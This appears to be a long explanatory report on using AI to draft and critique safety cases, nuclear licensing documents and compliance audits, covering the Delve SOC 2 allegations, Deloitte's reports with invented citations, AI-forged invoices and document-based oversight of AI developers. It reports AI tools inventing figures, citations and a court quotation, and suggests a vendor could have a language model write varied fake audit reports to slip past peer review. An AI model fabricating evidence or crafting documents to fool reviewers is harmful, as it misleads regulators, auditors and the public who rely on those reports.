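A safety case consists of a claim, evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. The manager of the hypothetical chlorine plant might claim that a leak from her largest tank would not harm anyone in the town. She argues that a broken pipe would release 5 kilograms of chlorine a minute, an alarm would sound within 2 minutes, and the crew would close the valve 10 minutes after that, so 60 kilograms would escape. Her model of how the gas spreads shows that the nearest house is safe if less than 100 kilograms escapes. As evidence she attaches the alarm test, the record of a timed drill and the output of the gas model.

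A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step from the evidence to the claim. Suppose the drill took place on a weekday afternoon, but at night a single operator has to cross the site and put on breathing apparatus, so closing the valve takes 20 minutes. Then 110 kilograms escape and the claim is false. Rewording the claim won't make the town safer, so the manager has to put a second person on the night shift or fit a valve that closes by itself, and then test the change. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for a small drone. The claim that it can fly safely in the current wind may be false if there is unexpected turbulence higher up.

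| Step | At the chlorine plant | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what could go wrong | Walk the site and talk to the night crew | Engineering |
| Decide what counts as safe | Work out how much chlorine the town could tolerate | Engineering |
| Produce evidence | Time the crew and run the gas model | Engineering |
| Collect existing records | Search the files for alarm tests and drills | Clerical |
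| Set out the argument | Write it up in the regulator's format | Mostly writing |
| Look for defeaters | Ask what would make each step false | Engineering |
| Keep the document consistent | Use the same shutdown time in every chapter | Clerical |

Real safety cases repeat this pattern many times. One for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so the clerical work alone is considerable.

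Even when AI only rewords a safety case, it can change the engineering claims. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, a talk on whether AI would help, Bloomfield (2025) described having Google's Gemini Pro turn 285 claims from real safety cases into simple logical statements and then back into English. The meaning changed or disappeared in 36 of them, or 13 per cent. One claim covered "internal and external" abnormal conditions, and the model dropped those words, which could leave a reader unsure whether an earthquake counted. The logical format was very restrictive, so ordinary editing would probably do less damage.

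### A 208-page draft in a day

American nuclear rules call for a safety analysis report, which serves much the same purpose as a British safety case. A company that tests a reactor with Department of Energy (DOE) permission writes one set of safety documents. To sell electricity later, it needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which expects the material in a different form.

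In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) announced in *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had made this conversion for a generic gas-cooled reactor. Gordian produced 208 pages in one day, a task that DOE says normally takes a team four to six weeks. The one-day figure excludes the expert review that followed, and DOE does not say how long that review took.

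The document produced by Gordian, an AI tool, covered only chapter 5 of a licence application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). Experts had written the safety documents that Gordian worked from and detailed instructions for each step, including which rules each section had to address and an order to state only what the tool could cite. The expert who reviewed the result thought it was about what one would expect of a "Revision 0", a first version for colleagues to correct.

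DOE says Gordian comprehensively identified the information that was missing or incomplete for an NRC application, but its announcement does not list the gaps. A spokesperson told Nuclear News that the tool had found missing, derived and inconsistent information across its sources, and that its output was incomplete because the preliminary documents were. Flagging gaps early is useful because the regulator then does not have to discover them months later.

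The same spokesperson acknowledged that Gordian needed to get better at telling a safety limit from an operating range. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs at 600 to 700 degrees and must never exceed 900. If a draft gave 900 as the top of the normal range, the number would be real and correctly cited, but an operator who followed it could run the reactor with no safety margin.

### One chapter from an old model

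The Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory published a more detailed trial in February 2026, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues used a Microsoft tool to draft the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a real test facility, which they assumed would host a hypothetical small reactor. The government's secure computing service limited them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from May 2024.

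Nuclear safety analysts read the chapter and found many faults. It listed the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the facility can host at most 20. It described emergency cooling and a boric acid control system, which belong to other kinds of reactor. In a section that the team examined separately, the tool put the limit on leakage from the containment building at 10,500 cubic centimetres a second. The limit in the design document was 5,500, and no source contained the higher figure. Some passages restated what a section ought to contain instead of supplying it. Others included the tool's own instructions or fragments of conversation between its AI agents.

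Despite this, the analysts thought the chapter was an acceptable first draft and estimated that it would save about half the time needed to write one by hand. The team later describes this saving as "demonstrated", but nobody timed two groups doing the same job. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding plan for the trial. Analysts would score the draft on a checklist that included time to completion and compare it with an approved human version. DOE staff would then review a draft as if it were a real submission. In the actual trial, the analysts gave only written comments. They had no approved version to compare the draft with because the team chose a newer template, and there was no mock review.

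The age of the model explains some of the errors. When the team gave the same section to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both stated the leak limit correctly. The team marked each draft out of 5 on four measures, and GPT-4o averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Claude averaged 5. Developers have released stronger models since. But GPT-5.2 also left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. An omission like this is harder to spot than a wrong number because there is no false statement to notice.

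The main limit of the trial is the choice of chapter, which a better model would not change. The trial used the opening chapter, which describes the site and summarises the safety case. The tool was given the engineers' hazard evaluation and failure analysis, so it did not have to work out what might go wrong. Halving the time spent on such a chapter may also save a smaller percentage of the time for a whole project. If a safety case takes 1,000 hours, with 300 for writing and 700 for analysis, halving the writing time saves 150 hours, or 15 per cent.

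DOE also said in its announcement that AI could cut both drafting time and regulatory review time by as much as 50 per cent. That figure is a projection from the plan for the Idaho trial, and the trial did not measure review time.

### Drafts that show what they cannot support

Invented facts are a serious problem in a licence application, so some developers have built tools that restrict what a model may write. In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear tried one on a small research reactor at Idaho State University that needs a new safety analysis report. They began with about 140 documents, including old safety reports, technical specifications and operating manuals.

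The software cuts these documents into passages and labels each one with its file, page and section. It has a list of the topics that the NRC's guidance requires in each section of the report. Before any writing starts, it searches for passages on each topic and warns the analyst if it finds none. The language model then receives only the selected passages. It must cite one for every factual statement and insert a visible marker wherever the passages do not cover a required topic. Afterwards, the software compares each sentence with the passages and flags any sentence that does not resemble at least one of them. It also looks for quantities whose values differ between chapters.

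The system went through all 53 sections in about 90 minutes and placed 201 gap markers in 28 of them. It found that two chapters gave different figures for the reactor's power because one relied on a design limit from before an amendment. Mandelli and colleagues argue that a human author might have written around such gaps without anyone noticing. This is plausible, since a manager can write that a task takes her crew ten minutes without ever having timed them.

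The first draft still had errors. One section said the reactor used highly enriched uranium, when its fuel is low-enriched. Another left out the fuel's unusual composition, uranium oxide mixed into polyethylene. In both cases the search had returned general NRC guidance written for other reactors, and the model followed it. The software also described systems the reactor does not have, until the team told it which to leave out. Three sections repeated themselves at length, and another failed because it had too much source material. The team fixed these problems by changing the instructions for nine sections, and reported no unsupported claims afterwards.

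Citations make a draft much easier to check, but some errors remain. The comparison between sentences and sources measures their similarity in meaning. "The building leaks less than 10,500" is very similar to "the building leaks less than 5,500", so a wrong figure could pass unless somebody opens the source. The source can also be wrong. The Nimrod's safety case gave a leak rate that its own maintenance records made doubtful, and a citation would only have shown where the figure came from.

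The markers also depend on a list of required topics. The software will show a gap if the list includes "time to close the valve" and no record exists, but it won't show that a night operator may need breathing apparatus if nobody thought to put that on the list.

### What engineers learn by writing

*Fission for Algorithms*, a November 2025 report by Guerra and Khlaaf for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large AI companies, argues that using AI to draft licensing documents reflects a misunderstanding of what licensing is for. Regulators ask for these documents so that the people responsible for a plant come to understand and control its risks, a principle that British nuclear regulators state explicitly. The document itself is a by-product of that work. On this view, even a perfect draft could leave the operator worse off if nobody there had to work out why the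 plant was safe.

At the chlorine plant, for example, when the manager writes that the crew will close the valve in ten minutes, she may wonder which crew and think of the night shift. If an AI has already written the sentence and cited the afternoon drill, she has less reason to ask.

Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that AI makes too many mistakes for nuclear work, and that reviewers would miss subtle ones because people tend to trust a machine's output. The argument about mistakes has weakened with time. It relies partly on a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, whereas the drafting tools give a model the relevant documents. Guerra and Khlaaf expect that careful checking could take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite a trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent, but those programmers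 used tools from early 2025. Better models would not weaken the argument about understanding, because it does not depend on how accurate the model is.

Two NASA engineers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), looked for evidence that language models could help with safety arguments. Their paper, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, identified 14 works, eight of which included some test of the models' performance. Some tests asked a model about safety-case notation, which is explained in manuals that anyone can find online. Others checked whether a model could reproduce parts of published arguments, which were mostly small academic examples that it could have seen in training. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet shown that the models worked for full safety arguments in any field.

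They also questioned the expected savings. Most of the cost of a safety argument comes from gathering data and thinking, so automating "some typing" may save little. The engineer's job also changes from building an argument to supervising one, and they knew of no good evidence on how well people do that.

Developers have several replies. The U.S. Department of Energy says that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate", so people remain responsible for design and validation. Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, argued in response to the NASA work that models are useful for compliance documents if developers restrict them to verifiable sources. The Idaho State pilot supports this with respect to invented facts. Neither reply addresses the objection about understanding, because an engineer can confirm that every sentence has a source without asking whether the plant has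 a hazard that no source mentions.

A third reply is that people learn nothing from much of the work in licensing. NRC staff spent more than 250,000 hours reviewing NuScale's small reactor design, and the review involved about two million pages, according to the plan for the Idaho trial. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, examined more than 1,200 documents exchanged between the NRC and developers of advanced reactors, and found no blocking issue in 95 per cent of the interactions. Dave concludes that AI agents could handle many of these exchanges. But a question that does not block an application may still lead an engineer to recheck something, and applicants may run into few blocking issues because they know the NRC will ask questions.

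Bloomfield distinguishes between the struggle that helps engineers understand their system as they produce a safety case and the struggle that is just inefficiency, such as following a reference through hundreds of pages. Bloomfield proposes measuring how automation affects each. A tool that finds a drill record in seconds removes only inefficiency, but if it also determines what the record proves, engineers may lose some of that understanding.

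### AI as a critic

If engineers learn something by writing a safety argument, using AI to criticize the argument might do less harm than using AI to draft it. A model can read a whole safety case and suggest defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) in minutes, without the social pressure engineers may feel to soften criticism of a colleague's work.

In one of the studies that Graydon and Lehman reviewed, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements in a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. It fully matched more than half the defeaters that people had found. The result has the weaknesses that Graydon and Lehman saw in other such tests, and it does not show whether the model could find defeaters that people had missed.

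In a 2024 study, two safety experts marked 171 AI-generated defeaters for the same accelerator and for a car's adaptive cruise control. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reanalysed the marks. A good defeater had to say what was wrong, where in the argument the problem was, and why it mattered, and each part could score 0, 1 or 2. One defeater for the accelerator said that the argument relied entirely on a single system for detecting stray particles, so a fault in that system could go unnoticed. This would give the experts something definite to investigate. A defeater for the cruise control said that its radar and machine learning might not be effective, but didn't point to any particular claim.

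For the cruise control, both experts gave full marks to most of the explanations of why a defeater mattered, but they often disagreed about which ones deserved less. They gave the same mark to 42 of 75 explanations, or 56 per cent. If each had assigned the same numbers of each mark at random, they would have agreed 57 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored about −0.02. Their highest score was 0.44, on where the problem lay. So these experts thought many of the suggestions were reasonable, but the number judged good would depend on which expert was judging.

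Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini separately for defeaters to a report from a real engineering project. Their lists overlapped on the main risks, such as faulty tools and incomplete requirements, and each had items the other lacked. Neither named the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, though they found the general class it belonged to. An engineer who followed up on that class might have found it.

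Bloomfield then borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. If each model lists 30 defeaters and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 30 / 18, or 50. The two lists contain 42 between them, so about eight remain unfound. On the real lists, a set of about 40 gave an estimated total near 70. Bloomfield called this speculation, and there is reason to expect the method to be too optimistic, because it assumes that the two searches are independent. Models trained on similar text are likely to find and miss the same defeaters, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total.

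Long lists of defeaters can cause problems too. Bloomfield found the exercise somewhat addictive and warned that it could swamp the key issues and displace thinking. Gohar and colleagues note that engineers often record defeaters poorly, which lets someone game an audit and project false confidence. With AI, a firm could attach 200 defeaters and 200 neat rebuttals to its safety case, and a reviewer would have to read them all to discover that none covered the night shift. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater, stating who found it, why it matters, how the team dealt with it and what risk remains. The cards would make genuine defeaters easier to follow up, but AI could fill in the cards too.

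### Infusion pumps and rare hazards

Medical devices raise the same question, and their hazards depend heavily on the patient. An infusion pump pushes medicine through a tube into a vein and sounds an alarm if the tube is blocked. Suppose the alarm goes off once half a millilitre has built up behind the blockage. This takes 30 seconds at a flow of 60 millilitres an hour, but 30 minutes at 1 millilitre an hour, a rate that might suit a newborn. If a software update doubles the threshold to reduce false alarms, it delays the alarm by another 30 seconds for an adult at the higher rate and by another 30 minutes for the newborn.

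*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on using language models in safety engineering, only a few of them about medical devices. In many, researchers gave a model a description of a system and asked what could go wrong. The models produced useful suggestions quickly, but the papers also reported generic or duplicate entries, weak remedies and missed rare hazards. Missing rare hazards is a serious fault because engineers are most likely to need help with those, while few would forget a common one such as a pump losing power.

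Their proposed system would treat each AI suggestion as a candidate, with links to the evidence, a list of assumptions and a record of the expert's decision. After the change to the alarm, it would find the earlier hazard analysis, the test results and any complaints about late alarms, and suggest that staff might not notice a blocked tube at low flow. An engineer would then accept, edit or reject the suggestion and give a reason. This could help with a common problem, since the person who changes the software may not know that somebody analysed the alarm five years ago. The system is so far only a design, with no trial results. Gangopadhyay and colleagues say they would not count it as a success if it only identified more hazards without improving the evidence or the review.

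### Does the draft start a search or replace it?

In most of these studies, researchers check whether the document's facts are right, whether each sentence has a source, or whether the document resembles one that people wrote. But a regulator needs to know whether AI helped the engineers find more of the hazards, and researchers can only learn this by watching the engineers work.

A trial could give several teams the same unpublished design, in which the organisers know of ten serious hazards. Some teams would work unaided, some would start from an AI draft, and the rest would write their own list of hazards before seeing the AI's. Suppose the unaided teams find six hazards on average, those that start from the draft find five, and those that write their own list first find eight. The same model would then have improved the results of teams that consulted it after writing their own list and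 worsened the results of teams that started from its draft. The organisers could also take the documents away and ask the engineers what would happen if a particular valve stuck, to see who understood the design.

Graydon and Lehman called for experiments on how people perform with these tools, and Guerra and Khlaaf report that the NASA review found no study of how automation affects the people supervising it. Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan an evaluation that would be an advance, because it uses unpublished devices and compares the results with experts' own analyses. But it compares three ways of using AI and has no group of engineers working without AI, so it could not show whether people search less once they have a draft.

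Until someone runs such a trial, how a firm uses the time it saves is probably a better guide than the quality of its draft. If AI saves the chlorine plant's manager two weeks of writing, she could use one night of that time to time the crew.

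## What has AI done to audits and compliance certificates?

An outside auditor could also time the chlorine plant's night crew and report the result to officials who will never visit. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, an American start-up that sells AI-assisted compliance, of writing auditors' conclusions before any audit took place. Delve denies the accusation. The dispute concerns a type of security report that most large American companies now expect from their software suppliers.

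### How a SOC 2 report is supposed to work

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report gives an accountant's opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards, and only a certified public accountant (CPA) may sign the opinion.

Suppose a small company sells staff-scheduling software to hospitals. It first describes its system and lists its controls, the measures it takes against particular risks. One control might require departing employees to return their laptops, since a former employee could otherwise sell one with patient records on it. The company also signs a statement that its description is accurate.

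The auditor then judges whether the controls suit the risks and tests whether the company applies them. In *Delve into compliance theatre*, the software entrepreneur Patrick McKenzie gives the example of a company that says 117 people left during the period. The auditor picks nine of them from the company's spreadsheet and asks when each laptop came back, a question that McKenzie says often alarms the staff. If 12 of the 117 laptops never came back, a random sample of nine has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The auditor has to choose the sample, because the company could easily find nine laptops that did come back.

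The finished report contains the auditor's opinion, the company's description and a list of every control, with the auditor's test and its result. The company gives the report to the hospitals. A "Type II" report covers how the controls worked over a period, often a few months. A security specialist quoted in IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that even a Type II report was never meant to guarantee security, since it covers only the listed controls and that period.

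McKenzie explains that so many companies need a SOC 2 report because a large company's own controls often require all its suppliers to have one, and each supplier then asks its own suppliers for the same. Purchasing software now sends many of these requests automatically. A start-up may need a report to sell a $15,000 trial to another start-up, and its founders will probably look for the quickest and cheapest way to get one.

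### Who pays the auditor

The hospitals rely on the report, but the software company chooses the auditor and pays the fee. This is an old weakness of auditing. In an experiment in India, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

Companies that sell compliance software have become another party to the audit process. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported in February 2026, before the accusations against Delve, that dozens of these vendors now dominate online searches for SOC 2 services. Most are not accounting firms and cannot sign an audit opinion, so some have built networks of small accounting firms that can.

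The AICPA's ethics staff are worried about the terms of these arrangements. According to Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, some vendors sell the software and the audit as one package and set the auditor's fee themselves. Contracts may also set a deadline for the audit, stop the auditor from criticising the vendor, or make the auditor pay for access to the evidence.

Suppose an auditor earns $2,000 a report and gets 100 clients a year from one vendor. If she refuses to give one of them a clean opinion, she may lose that client's $2,000. But if the vendor starts sending its customers to a more obliging auditor, she loses $200,000 a year. The vendor has a reason to switch if it has promised its customers a quick and painless audit.

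### The accusations against Delve

Two students who had left MIT founded Delve in 2023. Its main selling point was AI agents that would collect evidence, write reports and watch for gaps in compliance, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Investors valued it at $300 million in July 2025, and by January 2026 it claimed more than 1,000 customers.

In December 2025, several hundred of those customers received an anonymous email saying that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) analysed the linked files. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who claims to work for a former customer and to have investigated with people at other customers.

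| Part of a SOC 2 report | Who should write it | What DeepDelver alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The auditor | Delve wrote the same one for every customer |
| Statement that the description is accurate | The company | The company signed it |
| Description of the system | The company | Mostly Delve's stock text, plus a few paragraphs and two diagrams from the company |
| Controls | The company, often with advice | Delve's standard list |
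| Tests and results | The auditor | Delve wrote them in advance |

The leak included 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them for a stock sentence about security software and found it in 493. But a shared sentence in the description is weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest companies use templates too.

The test results are stronger evidence. All 259 Type II reports in the leak stated that the auditor could not test how the company communicates significant changes in staff roles, because there had been none. Even if only 2 per cent of companies make such a change in three months, the chance that none of 259 did so is about 1 in 190. All 259 also stated, with the same word missing, that the company had had no security incidents. According to DeepDelver, some files contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its system.

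DeepDelver, who was also a customer, says Delve's platform supplied minutes of board meetings that had never happened, ten ready-made risks, and a web page listing security measures, which a customer could publish before doing any work. DeepDelver's company accepted much of this material and used it to win business. Admitting this is embarrassing, which makes the account somewhat more believable, but it also means the customer knew some of its own evidence was false.

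### Delve's denial, and what followed

Delve's chief executive told customers that human error had exposed the spreadsheet, that the reports it linked to were drafts, and that their audits remained valid. On 3 April 2026 the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" by a malicious attacker who had used invented claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve says it is an automation platform that gives auditors templates and does not issue reports, and that its customers can choose their own auditors. Accorp, an audit firm that DeepDelver linked to many of the reports, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

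Templates could explain identical descriptions and lists of controls, and perhaps identical tests. They explain identical results less well, because nobody can know before an audit that a company will have no staff changes. Delve's best defence is that the files were drafts. If the results were placeholders that auditors replaced after doing their tests, the signed reports should differ from the drafts. DeepDelver alleges that auditors signed the drafts more or less unchanged. An investigator with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers could settle the question.

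Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, ended the relationship in early April. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive then apologised for operational gaps during fast growth and offered every customer a free re-audit by a new network of auditors. Gazetteer SF's *Doomsday for Delve* reports that its writer contacted all 11 customers named in the post, and that none of the handful who replied defended the company. These events show that people close to Delve lost confidence in it, but they do not establish fraud, since an investor may leave to protect its own reputation.

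Delve is also one of three defendants in a lawsuit over a data breach at the company Mercor, according to ComplianceHub. The lawsuit's claims are also allegations, and no court or regulator seems to have determined whether DeepDelver is right.

The accounting profession has responded to the general problem without naming any firm. Accounting firms in the United States undergo peer review, in which other accountants check a sample of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert warning reviewers that checking a single SOC 2 audit is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may compare about five of the firm's audits. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not tailor them to each client, the audits do not meet professional standards.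 The firm may then have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review its work.

### How much of this needed AI?

If DeepDelver is right, AI has done very little to audits and compliance certificates. The post describes Delve's product as having almost no AI, and the leaked text supports this. A language model asked to write 259 sets of test results would have varied the wording and would probably have supplied the missing word. A word processor's find-and-replace could have produced the leaked files.

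DeepDelver mentions two AI tools that partly worked. An assistant on the platform often warned that the supplied evidence was insufficient. Another tool answered security questionnaires from customers' clients, and completed about 70 per cent of one. But it relied on the company's policies, which were Delve's standard ones, so it gave potential clients answers that mentioned a 200-hour security test nobody had carried out. The false claim came from those policies, but AI spread it faster.

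Copied reports are also a problem beyond Delve. One auditor told the Journal of Accountancy in February that any five reports from certain high-volume firms would be the same apart from the client's logo. The auditor's firm competes with cheaper rivals, so the auditor has an interest in criticising them, but the AICPA's later instructions to peer reviewers describe the same fault.

Weak auditor independence is a better explanation than AI for how such reports could survive. The company wants a clean report, the vendor has promised one, and the auditor may depend on the vendor for clients. The customer who should object often doesn't read the report. DeepDelver says many large companies just ticked a box, much as Edelman's judges accepted the visible signs of compliance. Others didn't rely on the certificate the auditor had approved and asked to see the security test itself. DeepDelver's company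 had none to show and lost several sales as a result.

AI could make the next case harder to detect. The AICPA's reviewers look for identical reports, but a vendor could have a language model write a different one for each client, with suitable risks, varied sample sizes and an occasional minor fault for realism. Comparing five of these reports would reveal much less. A reviewer could still check whether the firm had enough time to do the work. If four auditors each work 1,800 hours a year and together sign 1,000 reports in that time, they can spend about seven hours on each. Good software might make that enough for a simple company, so the figure would justify examining the working papers but would not prove misconduct.

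### Deloitte's refund

In another case, nobody disputes that AI was involved. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment.

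Deloitte published a corrected version of the report in October 2025 and disclosed in it that the firm had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

A month later the Independent, a news site in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, found at least four false citations in a health staffing plan for which the province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI to support a small number of citations, and it stood by the plan's recommendations. The Australian department had commissioned its review to get independent assurance, which is also what people want from an audit, although neither report was an audit of accounts.

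Invented references are easy to catch because anyone can look them up. Suppose a report has 100 references and 10 are false. A reader who checks 20 at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the false ones. But suppose an audit report states that the auditor inspected 25 user accounts and found no problems. If a language model invented that statement, a reader has nothing to look up. Only someone who can see the auditor's working papers or the company's system could find out, and the customers who rely on the report can see neither.

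Rudge noticed that in places in the corrected Australian report, Deloitte had replaced one false reference with several real ones. Rudge took this to mean that the original claim had not rested on any particular evidence. The claim may still be correct, but a writer who reaches a conclusion first and looks for sources later will usually find some. Software can now check that every reference in a draft exists. A firm that uses it will avoid Deloitte's embarrassment, but its findings may be no better supported than before.

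### False invoices and screenshots

People can also use AI to deceive an honest auditor by fabricating the evidence she examines. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14 per cent of the fraudulent documents detected in September by AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, up from none a year earlier. This shows that people have begun to use the technique, but the figure is a share of detected frauds in employees' expense claims, so it does not show how often auditors of company accounts see false documents.

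Suppose a company invents a sale. An auditor who checks that sale will ask for the invoice, and perhaps the delivery note and the customer's order. A forger used to have to make all three look right and keep their dates, quantities and reference numbers consistent. An AI agent can do this for hundreds of sales in minutes, so consistency between documents supplied by the company is now weaker evidence that a sale took place. A payment confirmed by the bank, or a reply from the customer at an address the auditor found independently, keeps more of its value as evidence because the company does not control it.

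SOC 2 audits have relied heavily on screenshots, such as one of a settings page showing that a laptop's disk is encrypted. Even before AI, anyone could edit such an image or take it from the one laptop with the right settings. Compliance software can instead connect to the company's systems and collect the settings of every laptop directly, which the Journal of Accountancy reports even the vendors' critics value. This benefit depends on the software actually connecting to those systems, and DeepDelver says that most of Delve's "integrations" were forms for uploading screenshots.

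KPMG, which sells these audits, says that inspecting records or repeating a sample of transactions is generally more persuasive than asking staff or watching them work. An auditor who repeats a transaction herself has little need to decide whether a screenshot is genuine.

### What audit regulators have said

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has tightened its rules on electronic evidence for audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. When a company passes on electronic information that it received from outside, such as a bank statement or a customer's order, the auditor must now evaluate whether it is reliable, including whether the company could have altered it. The rule covers electronic information in general, but it is well suited to dealing with AI forgery, because a forged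 bank statement can deceive an auditor only if the auditor accepts the company's copy. The rule does not cover SOC 2 audits, which fall under the AICPA's standards.

In June 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published a review of how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including those that use AI. The firms had procedures for testing a tool before their staff could use it, but none formally measured whether the tools improved audits once in use. A tool that picks out unusual payments might find frauds that people miss, or it might lead auditors to stop looking at the payments it doesn't flag. The firms had no systematic way to tell which was happening.

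In guidance on AI published at the same time, the FRC accepted that auditors will use such tools and set out what they should document about them. A firm could meet that expectation with a well-written file, most of which a language model could write. The FRC's inspectors also examine completed audits every year, so they could check by hand some of the payments that a tool had passed as normal.

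## How much of the oversight of AI companies rests on documents?

The law mostly requires AI developers to produce documents. They must describe their systems and how they assess the risks, and some must also justify their decision to release a model. Officials can ask for more information or impose fines, but only some of the rules require testing by anyone outside the company.

### What developers must write

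The European Union's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and road traffic control. A company that sells a system for one of these uses must document how it built and tested the system, and have the system assessed for compliance before selling it. For most of the listed uses, the company may do the assessment itself. The Act came into force in August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. Those for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses like these.

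Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties, and they can show that they meet these by following a code of practice. Under the code, they write a framework describing how they manage severe risks in general. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models that includes their reasons for considering its risks acceptable.

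California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 100 trillion trillion computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027.

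| Rule | Main documents | Main readers | Outside check that the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | The assessor, and authorities on request | Only for some systems |
| EU code of practice | Framework and model reports | The AI Office | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Framework and a report on each new model | The public | None, but the report must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
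| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California's | The public and a new state office | None |

One document can satisfy several rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, is both the company's framework under California law and the public summary of its EU framework. In the security chapter, OpenAI mentions SOC 2 Type II evaluations. A reader reassured by these evaluations is relying on a second document, written by an auditor whom the audited company normally chooses and pays.

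*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists what developers usually promise in their safety frameworks. For example, they commit to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready, and to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities. To check the promise to halt, an outsider must know what the company's tests found and when.

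Courts can also test what companies publish. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, notes that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had misled consumers about how safe ChatGPT was. No court has yet ruled on the claims, and a prosecutor would find it hard to disprove a vague statement, such as the one in OpenAI's framework that it does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels.

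### Files about systems that do not exist

Almost no company has published the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) wanted such documentation to test whether language models could judge compliance, so they had a language model write 120 excerpts for *AIReg-Bench*.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2025. They first had it generate descriptions of fictional AI systems for eight uses, such as scoring loan applicants. They then gave it one article of the Act at a time, on a subject such as risk management or human oversight, and had it outline whether and how the system would break that article. Finally, the model wrote a passage like one the company might put in its file. The researchers steered two thirds of the excerpts towards a violation. Short instructions produced obvious and unrealistic violations,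 so they developed longer instructions with some of their legal experts.

In an invented but more realistic example of a violation, a bank states in its file that a trained employee reviews every loan the system rejects. Elsewhere in the file, it states that each employee reviews 400 rejections in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each rejection, which is hardly enough for human oversight.

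Six people with legal training, some of them still students, rated the excerpts, with three raters for each. They judged, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a large company would be to give such a text to its assessor. The median rating was 4, a high probability.

The experts also rated how likely each system was to comply with the article. Of the 360 ratings, 111 were 5 and 141 were 1 or 2. The experts agreed only moderately (0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because one was consistently harsh and another consistently lenient. On the risk management of one credit-scoring system, two experts gave a 5 and the third gave a 1.

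Marino and colleagues then gave the same task to ten language models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts most closely, scoring within one point of the median expert on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Other models were too generous. OpenAI's o3 mini scored higher than the median expert on 54 per cent of excerpts and lower on only 2 per cent. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less generous but also less accurate. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

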